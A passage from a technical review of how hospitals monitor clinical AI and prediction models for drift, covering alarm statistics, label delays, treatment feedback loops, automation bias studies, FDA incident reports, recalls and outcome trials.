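Subasri and colleagues do not report when performance began to fall, so it is unclear whether the alarm came before or after the decline. The dates of the laboratory changes don't settle this, because one passage places the BNP change in 2015 and the D-dimer change in 2018, while another reverses them. In any case, an alarm could come at most about two months before the outcome labels, because deaths within two weeks soon become known and the researchers allowed 60 days for outcomes to reach them.

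The paper doesn't report the number of false alarms over time either. The replay covered 550 days. With a daily test and a p-value threshold of 0.01, a hospital should expect alarms on about five or six of those days even if nothing has changed. Because consecutive windows share 13 of their 14 days, these alarms would probably come in clusters.

### Why the alarm worked in only one direction

The alarm went off when the researchers moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, but not the other way round. The monitor compares the outputs of a model trained on the original hospitals, so each direction involved a different model, and the result depends on what that model had learned as well as on the patients. The test alone can't explain the difference, because the MMD between two samples is the same in both directions.

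Subasri and colleagues suggest that nursing-home patients may explain part of the difference. In their preprint, these patients made up 11% to 12% of survivors at the two community hospitals and 4% to 10% at the five academic ones. But a model trained at academic hospitals, where such patients were less common, would then be expected to have problems at community hospitals, and that model transferred well.

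Cancer is a more plausible explanation, because it made up a larger share of admissions at the academic hospitals. They had 2.4 times as many admissions as the community hospitals overall, but 3.9 times as many for cancer. The preprint found that when a model moved from community to academic hospitals, its performance dropped more for cancer patients than for any other diagnostic group. Models trained at academic hospitals also learned from more patients and from five hospitals instead of two, which could make them more robust whatever the type of hospital. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

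A model that works when moved from one hospital to another may not work in the reverse direction, even within one city. Adding more community data made the model steadily worse at the academic hospitals, so it didn't solve the problem.

### Updating the model after an alarm

Subasri and colleagues also used the alarm to decide when to retrain the model. In a simulation covering March 2019 to August 2020, they trained the model further on recent patients whenever the monitor detected a change. Unlike the alarm, retraining requires labels, so this approach works only where outcomes arrive fairly quickly.

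The best results came from tests on 1,000 admissions with a p-value threshold of 0.01 and, as far as the description shows, retraining on 120 days of recent data. Training for too long made the model lose what it had learned from earlier patients. Retraining on all recent patients worked better than retraining only on those it had predicted correctly.

Subasri and colleagues report that updating the model after an alarm worked better than updating it at fixed intervals or leaving it unchanged. They report an AUROC improvement of 0.44 (standard deviation 0.02) over the unchanged model, but this can't plausibly be the difference between the two models' AUROCs. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56. If the updated model had reached 0.87, the highest value reported for any major group of diagnoses, the unchanged model would have scored 0.43, which is worse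 than random guessing.

Nothing else in the paper suggests such a collapse, and the figure appears in no table. It could be a misprint for 0.044, since other training methods produced gains of 0.04 to 0.05, but the paper gives no numbers that would confirm this. The results support the claim that updating helped, but not any particular size of benefit. The benefit may also be overstated, because the researchers appear to have chosen the settings on the same 18 months of data they used to measure it.

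### Monitoring hospitals without pooling their records

The Toronto researchers were able to combine records from seven hospitals, but privacy rules often prevent this. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a system that analyses images inside each hospital and sends only summary results to a shared dashboard. At least one author is affiliated with Newton's Tree, the company behind the platform.

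Researchers installed the software at two large UK hospital organisations and ran two commercial chest X-ray tools on 898 images at one and 564 at the other. Results reached the dashboard in 20 seconds on average. The monitoring was simulated, using X-rays taken before September 2024. The researchers had selected these to include enough patients of each sex and age group, and enough from each season, so the images did not reflect the usual flow of patients.

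FAMOS monitors each tool's answers with a running total called a risk-adjusted CUSUM. For every patient, a simple model first estimates from age and sex how likely the tool is to report a finding. If this probability is p, the total changes as follows:

- The tool reports the finding: add ln(2 / (1 + p))
- The tool does not report it: add ln(1 / (1 + p))

With p = 0.10, a reported finding adds 0.60 to the total and an unreported one subtracts 0.10. The total tends to fall while the tool behaves as expected and to rise if the odds of a reported finding have doubled. The alarm goes off when the total passes a limit. A second total tests for a halving of the odds.

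At the first site, the system raised four alarms. One tool reported too many cases of one type of lung opacity and too few of two aortic findings, and the other reported too many masses in the centre of the chest. Each running total had about a 5% chance of a false alarm over the study, and Luis and colleagues did not correct for the number of totals. If each tool had 20 findings, there would be 80 totals, and chance alone would produce about four alarms. The study had no confirmed diagnoses, so there is no way to tell which alarms were false or whether any came before a loss of performance.

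The system also flagged 78 of the 898 images as unusual, mostly because of poor positioning, medical devices or image artefacts. Flagging such images could help with quality control, but it isn't evidence that the patients changed. Luis and colleagues set the cutoff for flagging from the same images, and their method would flag slightly under 10% of almost any collection.

These results cover only one site because the platform deleted the other site's monitoring data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted them. A hospital that investigated an alarm two months later would also find the data deleted.

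The researchers obtained data from both sites on how often readers accepted the tools' answers. Over ten sessions, acceptance did not change at the first site, but the fitted rate rose from about 70% to 83% at the second. Readers there may have learned when to trust the tool or stopped checking it carefully, but the researchers can't tell which because they had no confirmed diagnoses.

### An alarm from a tool in use

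*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes an alarm from a live system at Clalit Health Services in Israel. Clalit used a model to predict which chronically ill patients were likely to need hospital care, so that nurses could follow up with them sooner. In mid-2023, its monitor detected a change in the values of lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme measured in blood.

Researchers then reran the model on data from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction to the LDH values. The account implies that the correction made no important difference, because LDH had little influence on the final score. The alarm had correctly detected a problem in the data, but it would have been a mistake to treat it as a warning that the model was failing.

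This check doesn't require outcome data, so a hospital can run it as soon as it knows which input changed and how to correct it. It measures only the effect of that one input on the scores and doesn't show whether the scores were accurate to begin with.

### Fewer false alarms or less delay

None of these studies measured both the detection delay and the number of false alarms for changes that occurred naturally in hospital data. Two simulations give some idea of how delay and false alarms are related.

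*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, a 2026 simulation of 30-day monitoring periods, found that the population stability index often gave false alarms when batches contained fewer than about 200 records. This index divides a variable into ranges and compares the share of old and new records in each. With ten ranges and a large reference sample, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.09 for 100 new records and about 0.009 for 1,000. A common alarm threshold is 0.1. The simulation did not use hospital records, but small hospitals could easily have batches of fewer than 200 records.

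*KAISEN* (2026) added artificial drift to data for clinical risk models to measure the downside of reducing false alarms. It compared alarm limits set at four and eight times the usual variation.

| | Lower limit | Higher limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between false alarms | 10 windows | 52 windows |
| Drifts detected in 48 runs | 41 | 38 |
| Average delay when detected | 1.46 windows | 2.87 windows |
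| Patients scored before the alarm | about 1,800 | about 3,400 |

If each window were a month, the lower limit would cause a false alarm about every ten months, and the higher limit about every four years. But a failing model would run for almost three months before the alarm with the higher limit, compared with one and a half with the lower. In another group of patients, the higher limit caused no false alarms, but the extra delay was even longer.

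*KAISEN* recommends no standard limit, because the right one depends on how much harm a delay could do and how much work a false alarm causes. It advises hospitals to set the limit using stable data from their own patients and to set it again when the population changes. A hospital most needs to rely on its alarm when its population is new, but it may not yet have the stable data it needs to know how often the alarm will be wrong.

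## Checking against outcomes that arrive late or are changed by treatment

To find out whether a model got worse, a hospital eventually has to compare the model's predictions with confirmed outcomes. This can take a long time even in a busy hospital, because only patients who have the condition provide information about sensitivity. Models that predict future events are also harder to check because if staff act on a warning and prevent the event, the warning looks like a false alarm.

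### How many cases a check needs

Suppose a model had a sensitivity of 0.85 at launch, and the hospital wants to notice if it falls to 0.75. Each sick patient is like a toss of a biased coin, which the model either flags or misses. The number of confirmed cases the hospital needs is approximately:

n = [1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.75 × 0.25)]² / (0.85 − 0.75)² = [0.700 + 0.364]² / 0.01 ≈ 113

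The 1.96 limits the chance of wrongly reporting a fall to 2.5%. The 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real fall of this size, to 80%. The square roots reflect how much the result varies by chance. If 2% of patients have the condition, the hospital needs 113 / 0.02 = 5,650 patients.

| Sensitivity falls from 0.85 to | Confirmed cases | Patients at 2% prevalence | Time at 500 patients a month |
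|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 30 | 1,500 | 3 months |
| 0.75 | 113 | 5,650 | 11 months |
| 0.80 | 430 | 21,500 | 3.6 years |

These times don't include the wait for each diagnosis. At about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, roughly the rate in the MASAI trial, the clinic would need to screen about 14,000 women to reach 113 cases. It would then have to wait up to two more years for the interval cancers.

The calculation also assumes that the hospital knows the original sensitivity exactly. If the 0.85 is an estimate, the hospital needs about 250 new cases and 250 old ones. To detect the same fall in a subgroup with a tenth of the cases, it needs ten times as many patients.

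Specificity is much quicker to check, because nearly all patients are healthy. Detecting a fall from 0.90 to 0.88 would take only about 1,900 patients.

The same delay can hold up repairs. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024) point out in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* that hospitals can't correct a model for some shifts until they have enough data from the new setting.

### What a test of performance can establish

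Dolin and colleagues proposed separate tests for changed data and for worse performance. They also distinguish between testing whether a model's performance has dropped too far from its original level and testing whether it has fallen below a fixed minimum. A model whose sensitivity falls from 0.95 to 0.85 fails the first test if the hospital tolerates a drop of at most 0.05, but passes the second if the minimum is 0.80.

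If a hospital tolerates some drop in sensitivity, it needs more cases to detect a larger one. For example, if the original sensitivity was 0.85 and the hospital tolerates a drop of 5 points, the test has to distinguish 0.75 from 0.80. That takes about 530 cases, compared with 113 to distinguish 0.75 from 0.85.

Both tests start from the assumption that performance is acceptable until the data show otherwise. With only 30 cases, a test would miss a fall in sensitivity from 0.85 to 0.75 about two times in three, so "no significant decline" may just mean that the hospital had too few cases. Dolin and colleagues describe the first test as useful for demonstrating sustained performance, but the absence of an alarm doesn't show that performance was sustained. To show that, the hospital would have to assume instead that sensitivity is 0.75 or lower until the data rule it out. If true sensitivity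 is still 0.85, this takes about 130 cases.

Dolin and colleagues also suggest marking each prediction as right or wrong and testing whether the combination of patient characteristics and correctness has changed. This test can reveal that errors have moved from one patient group to another while the total stayed the same. But it can also raise an alarm when only the mix of patients has changed, so the hospital would still have to compare error rates among similar patients.

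### Control charts and repeated looks

Few hospitals would wait 11 months before looking at the results. But if a hospital tests each month's new cases with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. If each monthly test instead includes all the cases collected so far, the tests overlap and the chance rises more slowly. It reaches about 19% after ten two-sided tests and approaches 100% as testing continues.

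Control charts, which plot a running statistic against an alarm limit, allow for repeated looks. The CUSUM, which the British chest X-ray study used for the tools' answers, can also track sensitivity. Each confirmed case changes the total:

- The model missed the patient: add ln(0.25 / 0.15) = 0.51
- The model flagged the patient: subtract ln(0.85 / 0.75) = 0.13

The total never goes below zero, so a long run of good results can't offset a later decline. On average it falls by 0.03 per case while sensitivity is 0.85, and rises by the same amount if sensitivity drops to 0.75.

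With a limit of 3, this chart would give a false alarm roughly every 670 cases and detect the drop after about 65 cases on average. With a limit of 2, it would give a false alarm about every 190 cases and detect the drop after about 40. At ten confirmed cases a month, the hospital can choose between a false alarm every five or six years with a delay of more than six months, and a false alarm every year and a half with a delay of about four months.

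Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, recalculate the alarm limit as patients arrive. They fix the total chance of a false alarm, say 10%, and spread it over the monitoring period. Their software repeatedly simulates outcomes for a model that hasn't changed, and sets each new limit so that the share of simulated charts that have raised an alarm grows to 10% at the planned rate. In their tests, false alarms exceeded the target when the hospital had too few patients from before monitoring to estimate how well the model worked.

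### Choosing which patients to label

A hospital that has to pay for each diagnosis can choose whom to check. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have the condition and the model flags 100, including 17 of the 20. A random sample of 200 patients would contain only about four cases.

The hospital could instead check all 100 flagged patients and a random 300 of the 900 others. It would find the 17 cases among the flagged patients and, on average, one of the three that the model missed. If it finds one, the estimated sensitivity is 17 / (17 + 3) = 0.85, because each unflagged patient in the sample represents three. The estimate still depends heavily on which patients are sampled. It would be 1.00 if the sample contained none of the missed cases and 0.74 if it contained two.

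Without this weighting, the estimate can be badly wrong. Doctors usually order more tests for flagged patients than for others. If they tested every flagged patient and one in ten of the rest, they would find 170 flagged cases and about 3 cases the tool missed among 10,000 patients. A simple count would give a sensitivity of 170/173 = 0.98. Statisticians call this error verification bias.

Active labelling selects the patients whose diagnoses should be most informative. Dolin and colleagues discuss choosing patients for whom the predictions of a model, or a group of models, are most uncertain, because errors are often concentrated among them. A hospital that chooses patients this way is less likely to find confident mistakes, such as missing a disease that doesn't show in the image. The sample is also harder than average, so the hospital must weight the results, which it can do only if every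 patient had some known chance of selection.

Some hospitals could use a faster substitute for the label, such as a billing code, a laboratory result, or readmission within 30 days instead of 90. Dolin and colleagues warn that these substitutes add errors and may become less reliable over time. For example, if a hospital changed how it billed for sepsis, a monitor that relied on billing codes might show a decline in performance even though the model worked as well as before.

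### When treatment prevents the predicted event

More labels don't help if treatment has changed the outcomes. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. If staff treat all 100 and the treatment prevents half of the deteriorations, 20 patients deteriorate. The hospital calculates a PPV of 20%, although 40% of the warnings were right.

| | No treatment | Staff treat all flagged patients | Staff treat a quarter of them |
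|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 20 | 35 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Observed PPV | 40% | 20% | 35% |
| Observed sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

A hospital that largely ignores the alerts therefore appears to have the better model, although 15 more of its patients deteriorate. In general, if treatment reaches high-risk and low-risk flagged patients equally:

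observed PPV = PPV without treatment × (1 − share treated × share of events that treatment prevents)

A hospital that accepted the 20% figure as accurate might raise the alert threshold to reduce false alarms. But 20 of the 80 apparent false alarms were for patients whom the treatment helped, and some of them would not receive it at the higher threshold.

A change in how staff respond can also hide a real decline in PPV. Suppose the patient population changes so that only 25 of 100 flagged patients would deteriorate without treatment. Staff also lose trust in the alerts and treat only a quarter of them, so about 22 deteriorate. The observed PPV rises slightly, from 20% to 22%, even though the PPV without treatment has fallen from 40% to 25%.

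Withholding treatment because of a prediction can make that prediction look correct. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a patient with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant, for whom a model predicts a 9% chance of survival. Doctors require at least a 10% chance before they use ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, which appears to confirm the prediction. If developers retrain the model on such cases, it will predict even lower survival for similar patients.

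These problems mainly affect models that predict what will happen to a patient. Treatment doesn't change whether a scan showed a tumour on the day the model read it. For diagnostic tools, verification bias is usually the bigger concern.

### Why retraining can make things worse

*Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) describes how staff who respond to predictions change the data that hospitals later collect. The paper argues that the better a model and the resulting treatment work, the faster the model will appear to deteriorate, and warns that refitting the model to new data may not be the best response.

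In the earlier example, treatment reduced the share of patients with a certain pattern of readings who deteriorate from 40% to 20%. A model retrained on the hospital's new records therefore estimates their risk at 20%. If the alert threshold is 30%, the model stops flagging these patients and staff stop treating them, so 40% deteriorate again.

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated such effects with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often doctors followed the predictions and how well the treatment worked, and compared models at 90% sensitivity.

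- **Retraining:** A model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of specificity after one round of retraining.
- **A new model after an old one:** A model that predicted death lost 8% to 15% of specificity if developers built it after the hospital had begun using a model for acute kidney injury.
- **Two models at once:** Each of these models reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

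The second result is a particular problem for hospitals because the developers of the new model may not know that another model influenced their training data. For example, preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the link between early signs of kidney trouble and death becomes weaker in the records.

The ranges are wide because the assumptions about doctors and treatments varied, and hospitals rarely know in advance which ones apply to them. The study simulated only yes-or-no predictions from tables of intensive care data, so the percentages don't carry over to other tools. Vaid and colleagues found no way of updating models that worked in every case.

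### Corrections and their assumptions

A hospital can avoid the effect of treatment by monitoring only untreated patients. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues show that this works for some measures but not others. Untreated patients mostly have low scores, so the AUROC among them doesn't represent all patients. But the hospital can still measure calibration by tracking how often untreated patients with the same score deteriorate.

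This requires one of two assumptions. The first is that doctors decide whom to treat using only the score and other information the monitor takes into account. The second is that doctors may also use unrecorded information, such as how ill a patient looks, but the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose 30% of all patients with a certain score would deteriorate without treatment, but only 20% of the untreated ones do, because doctors treat the sickest-looking patients. If the rate among untreated patients later rises to 35%, the risk for all patients with that score has increased by 15 points, provided the 10-point gap has not changed.

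The gap might well change if doctors noticed the model getting worse and relied more on their own impressions. When Feng, Gossmann and colleagues simulated such a change at the moment the model's performance declined, the chance of detecting the decline fell by 30%.

Too much trust in a model can also delay detection. In another simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and hardly anyone below it. Alarms came much later if the model had got worse mainly for high-risk patients, because few of those patients remained untreated. Trust made little difference if risks had also changed for low-risk patients.

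The researchers tested the method on old records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after an operation. They counted patients as treated if they had received at least two anti-nausea drugs. Monitoring began in December 2019 and the alarm went off in late 2020, but the chart suggested the change had begun in May. The delay was therefore around half a year, even though this outcome is known soon after surgery. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was COVID-19's effect on patients' health, a change in the type of patients who had surgery, or a change in how the department gave the drugs.

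*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares ways to monitor a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. Doctors can respond to a high predicted risk by scheduling a follow-up appointment within five days.

To estimate what the PPV would have been if no one had received follow-up, the hospital can take the flagged patients who went without it and weight each by the inverse of their probability of doing so. Suppose a random ten of 100 flagged patients don't get a follow-up appointment, and four of the ten return to hospital. Each of the ten counts as ten patients, so the estimated PPV is 40%. But with only ten patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 69%.

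If doctors decide freely who gets follow-up, the hospital has to estimate each patient's chance of going without it from the doctors' past decisions. A patient who went without follow-up despite having only a 1% chance of doing so would count as 100 patients. If doctors always schedule follow-up for some kind of patient, weighting can't help, because there are no patients of that kind without follow-up to weight. This is more likely to happen with a more accurate model, because doctors have more reason to follow it.

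| Method | What the hospital needs | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Count outcomes as they occur | Outcomes only | The effect of treatment on the results stays constant |
| Compare untreated patients with the same score | A record of who received treatment | Doctors use only recorded information, or the bias from other information stays constant |
| Weight patients by their estimated chance of treatment | A period after launch to learn how doctors respond to scores | Doctors use only recorded information, and every kind of patient has some chance of either decision |
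| Assign treatment at random | Random assignment with known chances | Every kind of patient has some chance of either decision |

In the simulations, monitoring the uncorrected PPV and NPV was the fastest way to detect that the model had got worse for everyone, partly because follow-up had already lowered the PPV before anything went wrong. In other cases it was among the slowest.

The best corrected method checked whether predicted risks were too extreme in any patient group, rather than checking PPV. It worked about as well when doctors decided as usual who got follow-up as when follow-up was assigned at random. But it requires separate predictions of each patient's risk with and without follow-up, and an alarm could mean the model was badly calibrated from the start.

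Random assignment sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up. It slowed detection when the change affected patients without follow-up, because it moved some patients out of that group, which was the larger of the two.

### Silent running, audits, withheld alerts and expert review

**Silent running** before launch, as in the Massachusetts sepsis study, gives outcomes that the model's alerts could not have changed. Doctors still treat patients on their own judgement, so the hospital learns how the model performs under ordinary care. In the first example, collecting 113 cases would take 11 months, during which the model would correctly flag about 96 patients without alerting their doctors. Withholding these alerts is easier to justify while nobody knows whether they help. A silent test before launch also can't detect a decline that begins afterward. A hospital can run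 a new version silently alongside the old one, but the old version's alerts will affect the outcomes used to judge both.

**Random audits** address missing labels by checking a random sample of patients, including some whom the model did not flag. In the earlier example, the hospital would have to check 300 unflagged patients to find one missed case. Rereading an image doesn't harm the patient, but a hospital can hardly take biopsies from hundreds of people with no sign of disease. Reviewing their records is safer but won't reveal a disease that nobody has diagnosed. An audit also can't show what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment.

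**Withholding some alerts** at random addresses that problem more directly. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues mention giving some patients' doctors no recommendation where this is ethical. Doctors can still treat these patients, so the comparison measures what the alerts add to ordinary care. If doctors would treat half of the flagged patients anyway, 30 of 100 would deteriorate without alerts and 20 of 100 with them.

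To detect this difference with 80% power, the hospital would need about 290 flagged patients in each group. About 29 more patients in the group without alerts would deteriorate than if that group had received them. Withholding useless alerts would not harm patients, but the hospital can't know beforehand whether the alerts are useless. It would also have to tell staff that some alerts are being withheld, or they might take the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is safe. Withholding alerts only for patients just above the threshold would reduce the risk, but the result would apply only to those patients.

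In **expert review**, doctors judge from the record whether a warning was justified. This requires no change in care, and reviewers may notice that a patient was already deteriorating when treatment began. But they have to guess what would have happened without treatment, and nobody can check the guess. Reviewers who see the model's score may also tend to agree with it, so the hospital should hide the score from them. At 15 minutes per record, reviewing all 5,650 patients from the first example would take about 1,400 hours, so most hospitals would have to review a sample.

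Davis and colleagues say that hospitals have long relied on staff complaints to discover that a model needs attention. They recommend this only as a last resort, because patients may be at risk before anyone notices a problem. Staff are also more likely to notice false alarms than to notice patients the model never flagged.

To correct for the effects of treatment later, a hospital has to record which predictions staff saw and how they responded. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking patients affected by predictions. Otherwise, future developers won't be able to tell patients who were never at risk from those saved by an alert.

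## Evidence linking model failure to patient harm

The studies of proxy signals described so far compared alarms and estimates with a model's performance. None checked whether patients fared worse after an alarm, so they can't show that any signal predicts injury. There is some evidence on the steps in between, in which the model misses a case, the doctor doesn't notice, and the patient is injured.

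### From a missed case to an injured patient

Suppose a hospital applies a model to 10,000 patients, of whom 2%, or 200, have the condition. If the model's sensitivity falls from 0.85 to 0.75, it misses 50 of them instead of 30. Doctors will find some of the additional 20 anyway, and some of the others will come to no harm from the delay:

additional patients harmed = additional missed cases × share that doctors don't catch × share of delays that cause harm

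If doctors at one hospital catch 70% of the 20 cases the tool misses, and one in five of the remaining delays causes harm, then 20 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 1.2 patients are harmed. If doctors at a second hospital catch 95%, the figure is 0.2, so the same loss of sensitivity harms six times as many patients at the first hospital.

The share of missed cases that doctors catch can also change while the model stays the same. With a sensitivity of 0.85 and doctors who catch 95% of the 30 missed cases, 0.3 patients are harmed. If the doctors come to rely on the tool and catch only 70%, the number rises to 1.8. That increase is larger than the one caused by lower sensitivity in either hospital, and a monitor that tracked only the model's inputs, outputs and accuracy would not detect it.

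Effects of this size are very hard to measure. In the first hospital, the number of patients harmed rises from 1.8 to 3.0 per 10,000. Detecting that rise with 80% power would require about 116,000 patients, roughly 20 times as many as detecting the fall in sensitivity. A study comparing injuries after alarms with injuries in periods without alarms would need about 260,000 patients in each group, even if every alarm were correct.

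### How often clinicians catch a wrong answer

In several experiments, researchers have shown clinicians deliberately wrong AI output to measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion of cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

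| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If doctors caught the 20 additional missed cases at these rates, between 2.2 and 3.2 patients would be harmed, depending on the doctors' experience. This probably overstates the harm, because a wrong BI-RADS rating doesn't always mean a missed cancer, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

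A radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, found a much smaller effect when it compared participants' accuracy before and after they saw an AI tool's feedback. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points. Participants gave their own answers before seeing the tool's, which may be why wrong feedback misled them less often.

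Training doctors to use AI does not seem to stop them from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI and then worked through six fictitious cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT. About 70% did so. For one group, the researchers had planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that three of the six cases contained errors, and that average diagnostic accuracy was 73.3% in this group and 84.9% in the other. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, accuracy on those was about 23 points lower.

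The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its answer is hard to check, and that showing them the reasons for an answer doesn't reliably help. If a tool misses more cases in a new population because more patients have faint bleeds, doctors will probably overlook many of the same bleeds. The share of the tool's errors that doctors usually catch would then overestimate the share of these additional misses they catch.

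None of these experiments followed patients, so they provide no estimate of how many delays cause harm. The one-in-five figure is an assumption, and the true share must differ greatly between a brain bleed and a slow-growing tumour.

### Why incident reports miss gradual failure

US rules require manufacturers to tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices, and about malfunctions that could cause either. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 943 reports on AI-enabled devices from 2010 to 2023. Of these, 857 described malfunctions, 84 injuries and 2 deaths.

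The categories are a poor guide to what happened. Each death report either said the device was unrelated to the death or gave no indication that it was involved. In one injury report, a patient needed an urgent procedure after a heart scan analysis was wrongly negative, but the manufacturer traced the mistake to a human analyst. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports. Most reports concerned a blood glucose meter or a laboratory system that identifies microbes, which are quite different from tools that read scans or predict sepsis.

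Other studies of the database had similar problems. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) classified 108 of 429 reports as potentially related to AI, and another 148 contained too little information to decide. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse-event reports for only 36 of 691 devices.

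A rise in reports is also hard to interpret. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes a navigation system for sinus surgery. The FDA received eight reports about the system in the roughly three years before the manufacturer added AI, and at least 100 afterwards. All of the reports are unconfirmed, and without knowing the number of operations, nobody can tell whether the rate of problems rose.

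When a tool's performance declines gradually, the main obstacle is that staff report one patient at a time. In the earlier example, the hospital has 50 missed cases instead of 30, but nothing distinguishes the extra 20 from the 30 that a tool with a sensitivity of 0.85 would have missed anyway. Babic and colleagues make the same point about calibration. If a model gives each of 100 patients an 80% risk and only 30 have the disease, it is badly calibrated, but no single patient's record shows this.

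Many injuries also go unreported. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists reasons for this, including that staff don't recognise the device's role or don't know how to make a report. Doctors who find a tool useless may ignore it. If staff reported one in ten of the injuries in the first hospital above, the loss of sensitivity would produce about one additional report for every 83,000 patients.

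Even a complete set of reports would rarely identify a change in population as the cause. MAUDE has no category for dataset shift. All 943 reports lacked the event's location, and about a third lacked its date, so an investigator can't check whether the problems cluster at hospitals whose patients differ from those the tool was developed on.

### What recalls can show

In a recall, a manufacturer corrects a product or removes it from the market, whether or not anyone has been injured. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices had been recalled, in 182 separate events. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these events. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for devices with it.

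About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance. Many hospitals first use a tool during that year, so unfamiliar patient populations may well have caused some of these errors. But users would also find a software fault early if it were present in every copy, and the recorded causes don't distinguish between the two. Devices cleared shortly before the study could only have had early recalls, which inflates the figure.

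*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43 of 903 devices were recalled. Devices with reported problems in how people used them had an estimated 3.3 times the risk of recall, although the 95% interval ran from 0.97 to 10.7. Ren and colleagues suggest that such problems may arise when hospitals use a device in settings unlike those it was designed for, but the codes they analysed don't record whether this happened. Hardware faults probably explain many of the recalls, since 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment were recalled, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices.

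Recalls are also unlikely to reveal a failure caused by local changes. If one hospital's patients change, its copy of the software is still identical to the copies that work well elsewhere, so the manufacturer may see no reason to recall it.

### Trials that measured patient outcomes

Few AI devices have publicly registered trials of any kind. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues examined every AI-enabled device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026).

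| | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results published in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Assessed on patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

The paper counted an outcome as patient-centred only if it was the trial's main measure and directly reflected survival, serious illness, quality of life or ability to function. Of the 34 trials, 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or another substitute, and three measured effects on hospital work, such as efficiency. The paper describes all 34 trials as prospective, but its breakdown lists four as retrospective.

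The count probably misses some evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through registry links on the FDA's summary pages, so the count might omit trials that began after authorisation and would omit manufacturers' unpublished studies. Shroff (2026) notes in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* that missing outcome data don't establish that the other devices are ineffective. But good accuracy results can't replace outcome data. The review *Benefits and harms associated with the use of AI-related algorithmic decision-making systems* stresses that accuracy doesn't imply better care for patients.

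The existing trials are also too small to provide much evidence about new populations. Nearly three-quarters enrolled fewer than 500 people, nine reported results for any subgroup, and only three did so by race or ethnicity. A trial with 500 participants would include about ten people with a condition that has 2% prevalence. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose outcome trials with at least 2,000 participants, which would include at least 40 such people on average.

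Even a large trial would mainly show whether patients do better with a working tool than without it. To learn what happens when the tool gets worse, researchers would have to track both its performance and patients' outcomes at several hospitals or over several years. The San Diego sepsis study tracked deaths before and after a tool's launch but did not examine a failure.

### Weighing missed cases against false alarms

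A hospital can still work out which losses of performance would matter most to its patients. Net benefit is a measure that puts missed cases and false alarms on the same scale:

net benefit = (cases flagged − w × false alarms) / number of patients

The weight w is the harm of one false alarm divided by the benefit of finding one case. If doctors would accept up to 19 unnecessary follow-up tests to find one more case, w is 1/19. Flagging a patient is then worthwhile if their risk is above w / (1 + w), which is 5% in this example. This rule works only if the model is calibrated.

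Suppose the model in the earlier example has a specificity of 0.90, which doesn't change when its sensitivity falls.

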